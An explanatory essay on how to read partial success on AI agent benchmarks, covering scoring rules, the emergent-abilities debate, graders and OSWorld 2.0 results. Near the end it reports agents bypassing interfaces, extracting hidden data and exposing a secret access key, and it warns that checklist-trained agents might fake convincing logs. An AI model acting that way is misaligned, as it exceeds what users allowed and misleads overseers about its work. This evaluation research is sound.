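# How to read partial task success as evidence about AI progress

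## What is partial success, and why is it read in different ways?

In AI testing, partial success is any result short of reliably completing a task to the required standard. A system may finish only some of the tasks in a test, or get through most of a long task but miss a step at the end. Such results are common when researchers test AI systems on realistic work, and people draw opposite conclusions from them. Some conclude that the system cannot do the job, while others note that its predecessor did much less of the job a year earlier and expect later systems to do the rest.

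Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Older benchmarks for language models mostly posed a question and checked the answer. Many newer ones test AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser or a file system to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, points out that testing an agent means testing both together. A score can therefore rise because the model improved, the harness improved, or both did.

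A person or program, called the grader, then decides whether the agent succeeded. Under the simplest rule, pass or fail, an attempt scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The share of tasks that pass is the full-completion score. This rule is close to how an employer judges finished work, and it leaves little room for argument, but it doesn't show how much of the task a failed attempt completed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, adds a second, finer score because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that made no meaningful progress and one that did nearly everything but skipped a final verification.

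### Four results that share one name

An invented office task will help to distinguish different results. An agent has to file an expense claim for an employee who has returned from a three-day conference. It must find the receipts in her e-mail, match them to her card statement, convert a hotel bill from a foreign currency, leave out a dinner that the hosts paid for, fill in the form, attach the receipts and submit the claim. The employer has nineteen similar tasks, such as updating a list of suppliers, and uses all twenty as a test.

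One form of partial success is solving some of the tasks in the set. An agent that passes ten of the twenty tasks has a full-completion score of 50%. If the expense claim is among the ten failures, the score doesn't show how close the agent came to filing it.

Another kind of partial success is succeeding on only some attempts at a single task. The output of AI models varies from run to run, so the same agent may file the claim correctly on one attempt and leave out the hotel on the next. If it passes four attempts out of eight, it has shown that it can do the task but isn't reliable enough to do it unsupervised.

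An agent can also complete some of the steps within one attempt. Suppose the grader divides the expense claim into ten checkpoints, intermediate results that it can verify separately, and the agent passes eight. The attempt scores 0.8 with partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for the amount of work done, but 0 under pass-or-fail scoring. Many people would call this a near miss, an attempt that fails the stated criterion but comes close by some stated measure. The choice of measure matters because an agent that does everything except press "submit" passes nine of the ten checkpoints, even though the employee doesn't get her money.

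In the remaining form of partial success, the work passes the check but is still not good enough to use. This form is easy to overlook because the score does not show it. The claim might pass all ten checkpoints and be recorded as a success, but an accountant then sends it back because every line is labelled "miscellaneous" and all the receipts are in one sideways scan. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 240 real freelance projects and found in early trials that work could satisfy the items on a checklist yet fall short of professional standards. They therefore used human evaluators to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

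A single percentage may not show which of these results produced it. Suppose the agent tries each of the twenty office tasks eight times and passes 80 of the 160 attempts, or 50%. It might have passed ten tasks every time and the other ten never, and the employer could then probably hand over the first ten now. Or it might have passed every task four times out of eight, and the employer could then hand over none of them without checking the work, even though the agent can sometimes do each one. If the 50% is average partial credit instead of a pass rate, the agent may never have finished a task. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, guards against some of this confusion by running each of its 25 tasks eight times and reporting average partial credit beside the rate of full passes.

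### Reliable now, or getting closer?

Readers can disagree about what a score means even when they know exactly what it measures. They may judge it by whether it meets a fixed bar (a threshold reading) or by how it compares with earlier systems' scores on the same measure (a trend reading).

Suppose last year's agent passed two of the twenty office tasks, this year's passes ten, and the employer wants nineteen before it will stop assigning the work to staff. On the threshold reading, the agent has failed by a wide margin. On the trend reading, its score has risen fivefold in a year. Both are true, and which one matters depends on the decision. A manager deciding whether to let the agent file claims this month needs to know whether it is reliable now. If she were instead about to sign a five-year contract with an outside claims processor, she would need to know whether the technology is getting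 closer to being reliable. She might reasonably ask for a shorter contract because the agent is improving, even if she would not use it yet.

Press coverage often gives only one of the two readings. In July 2026 a trade publication ran the headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, 2026), about a new benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. That is a threshold reading, and it may describe the tested agents fairly. But without an earlier failure rate to compare it with, readers can't tell whether agents are improving.

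The Remote Labor Index gives both readings of one benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, which they called "near the floor", but also that models were steadily approaching higher rates. They could make both observations because they used two measures. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judged an agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The Elo rating, a method also used in chess, ranks agents by comparing their work in pairs, so it can show that one agent did better than another even when both failed the project.

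Less than eight months after the benchmark's release, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best automation rate of 15.8%. About five projects in six still failed, but the rate was more than six times the original one. The newer models also had a stronger harness, so the models alone may not account for the whole rise, though the distinction matters little to a client who only wants the project done.

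People make mistakes when they use one reading to answer a question that calls for the other. Someone who concludes from today's failure that success must be decades away is using a threshold reading as a forecast. A company makes the opposite mistake if it puts an unreliable agent in charge of payments because the agent's scores are rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the two readings separate. It judged reliable automation of long or complex tasks infeasible at the time of writing, and also observed that the complexity of the tasks agents could automate was increasing rapidly.

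"Getting closer" may mean getting closer to a perfect score, to usable work or to replacing the person who does the work, and evidence for one of these can be weak evidence for another. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* discusses a well-known study of time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. The essay accepts that the trend is real but rejects the conclusion many readers drew, that AI able to replace most workers was five years off. This is partly because the study covered tidy technical tasks with clear success criteria. The essay also notes that by 2018 language models had overtaken people on a reading comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, take a similar view of the Remote Labor Index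 and two comparable benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are self-contained enough that even high scores would not imply the full automation of a profession.

### How far should a near miss move a forecast?

Once a threshold is fixed, we can tell fairly directly whether a result meets it by comparing the two. Whether full success is near has to be inferred. Probability theory lets us make that inference by considering how much more probable the result would be if full success were near than if it were far off.

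The comparison is called a likelihood ratio. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* illustrates it with a murder mystery. If Professor Plum were the killer, there would be a 25% chance that he used a knife. If Mrs. White were the killer, the chance would be 5%. Learning that the killer used a knife therefore favours Plum over White by 5 to 1. Plum may still be probably innocent if he was a very unlikely suspect to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* states that this ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and that the evidence affects the final probabilities only through it.

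In the expense claim example, "near" means that within two years some agent will file claims like this one correctly 99 times out of 100, and "far" means that none will. Before seeing any result, a reader gives "near" a probability of 30%, which is her prior. An agent then passes eight of the ten checkpoints. She judges that such a result has a probability of 60% if "near" is true and 20% if "far" is true, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

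Her updated probability, the posterior, comes from weighing the two ways in which the result could have arisen:

- near, with this result: 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18
- far, with this result: 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14
- posterior for near: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14) = 0.5625, or about 56%

The near miss raised her estimate of success within two years from unlikely to slightly more likely than not. This is a large change, but it still leaves a 44% chance that no agent succeeds in that time.

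Now suppose the eight checkpoints were steps such as opening the mailbox, finding the form and leaving other documents alone, which every system passes, even those with no prospect of finishing the claim. The result would then have the same probability in either case, say 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1, the calculation becomes 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.42), and the posterior is 30%, where she started, although the agent's score is still 0.8. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Apple desktop computers, includes some checkpoints of this kind that check whether the agent has left existing files undamaged. They are sensible, because a careless agent can do real harm, but an agent that did nothing would pass them.

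To be consistent, optimists who count a near miss as evidence that success is near must also count the absence of one as evidence that it is far. If a score of eight or more has a probability of 0.6 when success is near and 0.2 when it is far, then a lower score has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8. The ratio is one half, so a lower score should reduce the reader's estimate that success is near from 30% to about 18%.

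Different priors explain much of the remaining disagreement. If two people both assign the evidence a likelihood ratio of 3, one who started at 5% ends at about 14%, and one who started at 70% ends at about 88%. They can agree on every fact about the test and on the strength of the evidence, and still have opposite expectations.

Repeated results also need care. If a second agent passed eight checkpoints too, and its result were independent evidence of the same strength, the reader could apply the ratio of 3 again and move from 56% to about 79%. But if both agents pass the same eight checkpoints and fail the same two, their results are hardly independent. After seeing the first result, the reader would largely expect the second whether full success is near or far, so its ratio should be much closer to 1.

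The 0.6 and 0.2 are invented, and no leaderboard reports the real values. A forecaster can estimate them partly from which steps the agent missed and partly from history. The history has to include both how often similar near misses appeared shortly before systems succeeded and how often they appeared when systems then went years without succeeding. A list of past successes gives only the first count, but the ratio depends equally on the second.

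## Why can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

When one mistake makes a long task fail, small improvements on each step can greatly increase how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose the agent now has to process a full quarter of the employee's expenses, which takes 50 steps. It gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each step multiplies the chance of success by *p*, so the probability of getting all *n* steps of a task right is *p*ⁿ.

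| Success rate per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Probability of full success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.5% | 0.25 | 78% |

When an agent's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on the whole job rises from 8% to 61%. An employer who sees only whether the job came out right would think the agent had suddenly learned it, while a grader who counts correct steps would see a rise of four percentage points.

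When mistakes are rare, halving the mistake rate per step has nearly the same effect as halving the number of steps, so the new probability of completing the whole task is roughly the square root of the old one. Starting from 0.5%, repeated halving raises that probability to about 7%, 27%, 52%, 72% and 85%. The mistake rate falls by the same factor each time, but the probability of completing the whole task rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

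The same arithmetic applies to the length of task an agent can manage. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% accuracy that length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.5% to about 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that gains in step accuracy that look negligible on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

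Small tests make the early part of the curve look flatter than it is. An agent with a 0.5% chance of full success has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 attempts. An agent that gets only 80% of steps right would succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. Both would probably score zero, although the first makes half as many mistakes as the second.

### When the steps are not independent

In real tasks, the outcomes of steps usually affect one another or share a cause. Suppose half the employees keep tidy records and half keep messy ones. The agent gets 99% of steps right with tidy records and 81% with messy ones. Its average is 90%, so the formula would give a full-success rate of 0.5% for 50-step jobs. But it actually finishes about 61% of the tidy jobs and almost none of the messy ones, or about 30% overall. If all 50 steps always succeeded or failed together, the full-success rate would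 equal *p*, and gains in *p* would not be amplified.

An average can also hide a single step that the agent cannot do. An agent that performs 49 steps perfectly and always fails the fiftieth averages 98% per step. Its real chance of finishing is zero, although raising 98% to the 50th power gives 36%.

The success rate per step may also fall as the task gets longer. *h1* (2025) chained school mathematics problems together, so that a model had to carry results from one problem to the next. The model solved well over 80% of single problems, so it would have solved roughly 50% of four-problem chains if the problems were independent. It actually solved 6.7% before it was trained on longer chains.

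An agent that corrects its own mistakes is more likely to complete the whole task. If it gets 95% of steps right at first and then fixes four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps remain wrong, and full success rises from 8% to 61%. Better checking could therefore produce an apparent jump even if the agent's first attempt at each step did not improve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that models do not keep a constant step accuracy over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes.

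The formula *p*ⁿ explains how a jump can arise, but a forecaster can't reliably predict the pass rate by raising a leaderboard's average partial credit to the fiftieth power.

### The claim that abilities "emerge"

Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether such jumps are real changes in language models or effects of the scoring. The argument began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measured a model's size by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and by the computation used to train it. They concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

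"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic as one of its main examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

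A task on which models score at chance may still become solvable with larger models, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's later PaLM model, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without the architectural changes they had proposed. Wei and colleagues still warned that some abilities might never appear, and that others might appear but stop improving before they reach the desired level.

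*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* suggests that scoring might explain some of the jumps. An exact-match rule, which gives a long answer credit only if every character is right, could make gradual improvement look sudden. On six tasks, the paper also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the correct text. The loss improved among small models even while their scores stayed near chance. The paper still calls scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model gives a single answer and there are no intermediate steps to credit.

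### Are the jumps a mirage?

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule could account for most of the reported cases. Their model begins with the loss on a single token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a group of digits. This loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model of size *S* has a loss of (*S*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, its probability of getting one token right is

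*p* = exp(−(*S*/*c*)^α).

An answer of *n* tokens is then entirely correct with probability *p*ⁿ, as in the expense example. Smooth improvement on each token produces a sharp rise in exact matches, and the rise is sharper for longer answers. The paper acknowledges that tokens are not really independent and uses the formula as an approximation.

They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. Under exact match, scores for the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then used token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. If the correct answer is 10,458 and each digit is a token, 10,448 is one edit away, though exact match gives it zero. On this measure, scores for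 the same answers improved smoothly with model size.

The authors then gave the models more sums, so that the test could detect very low success rates. Even under exact match, the smaller models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as *p*ⁿ predicts. The small number of models also made the improvement look more sudden. There were only four, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so gradual improvement across that range would look like a single jump.

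Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the claimed cases. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed there. Multiple-choice grade gives a model 1 if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

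A benchmark score can jump even when the tasks don't involve a long chain of steps. Suppose that on a multiple-choice question, a model's probability for the right option rises from 30% to 40%, while its probability for the most tempting wrong option falls from 45% to 35%. The right option moves from second place to first, and the grade goes from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the benchmark score jumps.

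Finally, the team produced jumps on purpose in image models, where researchers had not reported emergence. Their classifiers improved smoothly when they scored each picture separately. When they gave credit only for classifying every picture in a group correctly, a new ability seemed to appear as the models grew. They got a similar result from networks that compress and reconstruct images, by counting a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

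The vision experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but they can't show that it created every jump in language models. If researchers scored most tasks with the two metrics behind the 92% figure, we would expect most jumps to appear under them anyway. The rescoring of fixed answers is stronger evidence because only the scoring rule changed.

### Wei's reply

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, answered the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that people often want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help show whether the model can add.

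A user who needs correct sums gets little from a model that usually gets one digit wrong, which is a good argument for a threshold reading. But if earlier models guessed wildly and later ones get only one digit wrong, that improvement gives her some warning that correct sums may be coming.

Wei's objection about prediction is harder to answer. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast exact-match performance, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team had found that loss improved steadily while scores stayed flat, yet they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. It is much easier to show afterwards that edit distance had improved all along. For arithmetic, the *p*ⁿ relation offers a way to convert one measure into the other, but Schaeffer's team had tested it on only two kinds of sum and four models.

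Wei also pointed to tasks where finer measures didn't remove the jump. On one, which required models to convert words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even cross-entropy loss changed direction abruptly. On another, several metrics that give partial credit rose at the same model size as the stricter score.

Such examples would refute a claim that every jump comes from scoring, but the mirage paper did not claim that. It said that large language models might still have emergent abilities and that its case concerned only those already claimed. Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The experiments don't support a claim that broad. They show that a smooth measure existed for particular tasks, not that people will be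 watching the right one when a more consequential ability develops.

Later work found that an ability can also appear abruptly for reasons other than the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. A model with even one layer too few can't do the task, and giving it partial credit doesn't change that.

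Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of small models to add, changing only the random seed, which sets things like a model's starting values. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that handled longer sums well and one that did badly. A researcher who trained only one copy at each size might see smooth progress or a sudden jump, depending on which group each copy fell into.

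*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergent abilities as among the most interesting effects of scale, but notes that their suddenness is contested. The evidence suggests that some jumps result from the scoring, while others still appear when the metric changes. We can't tell which kind has occurred from a sudden rise on a pass-or-fail test alone.

### Can we choose the smooth measure in advance?

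A forecaster needs a measure that changes before the rate of full success does, and needs to know how the two are related. Training loss is the obvious candidate because developers can predict it well from the amount of computation they use. But it is hard to predict performance on a particular task from training loss.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this question using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability a model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a set of school science questions, this probability was closely related to training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, as a multiple-choice test does,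 the relationship was equally close for only about 40% of them. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. If it spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even an accurate forecast of the probability on the correct answer isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A measure can also rise without any visible jump and still be hard to forecast. The Brier score, for example, smoothed LaMDA's results in 2023 but didn't solve the forecasting problem.

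The problem also affects tasks outside this set. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related pretraining loss to task performance. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance was noisy, jumped, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell. Experimental details also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's models showed a clean trend while another's rose and fell. The two groups' setups differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

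More encouraging results came from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from training computation. Writing *Q* for accuracy and *C* for computation, they used

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α,

where *A* and α are positive numbers that they estimated separately for each benchmark. This has the same form as the mirage model. If *Q* = *p*ⁿ, then −log *Q* is *n* times the loss per token, so a loss that falls as a power of computation gives exactly this kind of curve. The team fitted it to smaller training runs and then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points. It was largest, at nearly six points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

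Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This limitation matters for near misses. They could predict how an ability would grow once it was visible, but their success is much weaker evidence that anyone can predict when an ability that still scores zero will appear, which was Wei's concern.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for evidence of ability in models that can't yet solve a task. They gave each model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each token. A model that couldn't produce the solution might still predict a crucial step when given the text before it. The researchers built 80 measures from these predictions, weighting the tokens in different ways, and compared them with the performance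 of 18 models on six difficult benchmarks.

No single measure worked well everywhere. Even the best one, picked with all the results in hand, had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the models' real performance, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A combination of measures learned from some benchmarks and tested on others reached 0.81, against 0.36 for ordinary cross-entropy loss. In a separate experiment, the team used early stages of training to predict accuracy at up to 18 times as much computation, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

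These results partly answer Wei's challenge. Forecasters can sometimes learn in advance which fine-grained signals matter, at least when they have expert solutions and similar tasks with known scores. But a ranking of models only shows which is likely to do better, and forecasters also need to know how much a model must improve before it completes the task. For a long office job or an open-ended research project, an expert solution may not exist yet.

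### One research task, twelve models

A small exercise from 2026 shows how the choice of score affects apparent progress on a longer task. A researcher asked twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The experiment uses images of handwritten digits. A program acting as judge receives only six pixels of an image, and two simulated debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Each model therefore had to write code to train the judge to work from so few pixels and to run the debate.

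The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts. When each attempt was judged as a whole, almost all of those by models before GPT-5 failed. From GPT-5 onward, most attempts substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6. On a pass-or-fail chart, the ability would seem to appear suddenly with GPT-5.

The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. That model could define a digit classifier but got other essential parts wrong, such as training it on so few pixels. GPT-4 Turbo often left empty placeholders where the difficult code should have been. In one of its three attempts, o1 built a working version of the search that the debaters use to choose their moves. GPT-4.1 and o3 came closer still. Their code looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the dishonest debater's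 turns, which made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete.

The *p*ⁿ formula gives a rough idea of why the overall result changed so late. If the 14 requirements were independent and equally hard, a model that met 10 on average would meet all of them about 1% of the time. A model averaging 12 would do so 12% of the time, and a model averaging 13 would do so 35% of the time. The average would therefore rise most of the way to 14 before the model had a reasonable chance of complete success.

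This is a clear example of measurable progress before success, but it is only one task, with one author and three attempts per model. The experiment was already public, so later models may have been trained on more related code. The author also knew what a correct solution looked like when writing the requirements. Someone studying an unsolved research problem in 2023 could not have written such a list with the same confidence, and might have counted steps that turned out not to matter.

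The exercise also covers a task that models eventually completed, so it provides only part of the history needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. A researcher could collect the rest by fixing the requirements for a set of unsolved tasks now, publishing them, and scoring each new model against them.

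## How is partial credit scored, and what does a high partial score show?

In the debate exercise, the researcher gave the 14 requirements equal weight. Another might have given a working debate more weight than a correctly defined classifier. Anyone who scores partial success has to decide how to divide the task, how much weight to give each part, and who or what will check each one. These decisions alone can change which of two agents looks better.

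### From checkpoints to a score

The designer of a test first lists checkpoints, which are results that a correct solution must contain, and gives each one a weight. For the expense claim, "the hotel bill is in the right currency" works as a checkpoint because a grader can verify it on the form. "The agent understood the travel policy" doesn't, unless the understanding produces something the grader can check. After the attempt, the grader adds up the weights of the checkpoints the agent met.

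Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, write the sum as

score = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ,

where *c* is 1 if the agent completed that subtask correctly and 0 if it didn't, and the weights *w* add up to 1. In one of their tasks, the agent has to repair a program that sends a database far more queries than it needs. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the supplied tests 0.20.

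Suppose agents A and B both find the cause but fail the tests. Agent A reduces the queries but damages some of the data. Agent B leaves the data intact but doesn't reduce the queries. The table shows what happens if the designer swaps the weights of the two middle items.

| Subtask | Original weight | Swapped weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
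| Reduce the queries | 0.35 | 0.20 | yes | no |
| Keep the data intact | 0.20 | 0.35 | no | yes |
| Pass the tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | no | no |
| **Score with original weights** | | | **0.60** | **0.45** |
| **Score with swapped weights** | | | **0.45** | **0.60** |

The swap reverses the ranking, and equal weights would produce a tie. Neither set of weights is wrong. A team with a slow website and a good backup might prefer A, while a bank would probably prefer B. One agent ranks higher under any positive weights only if it meets every checkpoint the other meets and at least one more.

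Some benchmarks also give partial credit within a checkpoint. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and takes the weighted average. If the agent has to reproduce a published measurement, for example, it gets full credit for a value close enough to the original and less as the error grows.

Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six subtasks, ordered from simplest to hardest, so the first half of the points is usually easier to earn than the second. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the agent has handled half of the task's difficulty.

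### Can the grader tell what happened?

A program is the most consistent grader when it can inspect the result, such as an amount in a form or the output of a test. It can still mark good work wrong, for instance over a harmless difference in formatting. Other checkpoints need judgement. *OSWorld 2.0* uses an AI model to judge, for example, whether an e-mail suits its context. These judgements account for 11.5% of the total score across the benchmark, and at most half of the score on any one task.

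People don't agree perfectly about checkpoints either. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) asked four raters to assess 60 logs of agents attempting security exercises, with two raters per log. A log records an agent's actions and the outputs it received. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.78, which is high, but each log took people with security knowledge up to several hours at first and just under an hour after practice.

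The team then tried to replace the raters with two AI models, one to summarise the log and another to judge the checkpoints from the summary. The best pair's agreement with the human raters was 0.72, nearly as high as the raters' agreement with one another. With the same judge but a different summarising model, agreement fell to −0.26, worse than chance. A benchmark can therefore have sensible checkpoints and a capable judge and still produce bad scores if the summaries leave out evidence the judge needs.

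Sometimes the evidence was never in the log. An agent may save a spreadsheet without opening it again, so the log shows the command but not the contents of the file. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, let their model judge answer yes, no or "abstain" for each item. It could rely on displayed outputs and file contents, but not on the agent's own claims. Their score is

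yes ÷ (yes + no).

If the judge marks five items yes and one no, and abstains on three, the score is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Counting the abstentions as failures would give 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56. Readers need to know how many items the judge could decide in order to interpret either number.

On one task, an analysis of sales data, the log supported all nine items on the checklist, so the attempt scored 1.0. But the benchmark's own test rejected the file the agent had saved. Qin's team also computes a version of the score that adds the official result as one more item, which lowers this attempt's score to 0.9. People aren't much better at identifying failures from logs alone. Raters who saw only the logs gave an average of 8.9 out of 10 for progress to attempts that had passed the official test, and 7.9 to attempts that had failed it.

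The problem was worst on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. The judge abstained on 42% of items, and in 58 of 74 pairs it gave a successful attempt and a failed one the same score. On the team's main collection of 87 tasks, a randomly chosen passing attempt outscored a failing one about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. When the judge gave a single overall mark instead of using the checklist, the figure fell to 62%, though the difference is small enough that it might be due to chance. Partial credit scored from logs is some evidence of success, but a high score alone does not show that the work was nearly finished.

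### Points that come easily

A checkpoint inflates the score if an agent can pass it without doing the intended work, as with the checks for undamaged files in MacAgentBench. Other checkpoints reward the wrong work. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the places along the route would also give credit for a driving route. The paper describes searching for such loopholes by hand, with tests written by coding agents, and by reading the logs of trial attempts.

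Li and colleagues tried to limit easy points by weighting the tests. The agent can see some simple tests, mostly of commands and file formats, but these carry little weight. Most of the credit depends on harder, hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, so an agent gains little by fitting its program to the visible examples.

Graders that check only the final state can also give credit for work that a user would object to. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on about a third of tasks, and on about 14% they extracted hidden data from an application. One agent uploaded a software project as requested but also exposed a secret access key. The benchmark audits such side effects separately, so a high partial score doesn't rule them out.

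A simple precaution would be to run an agent that does nothing and publish its score. If it gets 0.3, an agent that gets 0.5 has earned only 0.2 of the remaining 0.7, or 29%. Qin and colleagues ran a similar check on four attempts in which the agent had done no substantial work, and all four scored zero. They also warn that an agent trained using checklists might learn to produce convincing log entries without meeting the requirements, because each item gives it a small target.

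### OSWorld 2.0: half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, shows how much partial credit and full completion can differ. It contains 108 office, creative and technical tasks, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, about 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. In one task, which closely resembles our invented expense claim, the agent has to read a policy, find receipts and bank charges, recover the employee's details from an old report, and respond to an e-mail that arrives while it is working.

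In the main results, each agent could take up to 500 steps. The table's last column is calculated from the two scores, on the assumption that every completed task received full credit.

| Agent | Partial credit | Full completion | Tokens written per task | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 224,000 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 37,000 | 42% |
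| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 150,000 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | 186,000 | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 71,000 | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% | 63,000 | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% | 29,000 | 19% |

The four strongest agents score between about 41% and 54% on partial credit and complete about 8% to 20% of tasks. The best agent completes two and a half times as many tasks as the fourth but earns only about a third more partial credit. GPT-5.5 earns slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. But with 108 tasks, a completion rate near 20% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences, such as the one between the two Opus models, may be due to chance.

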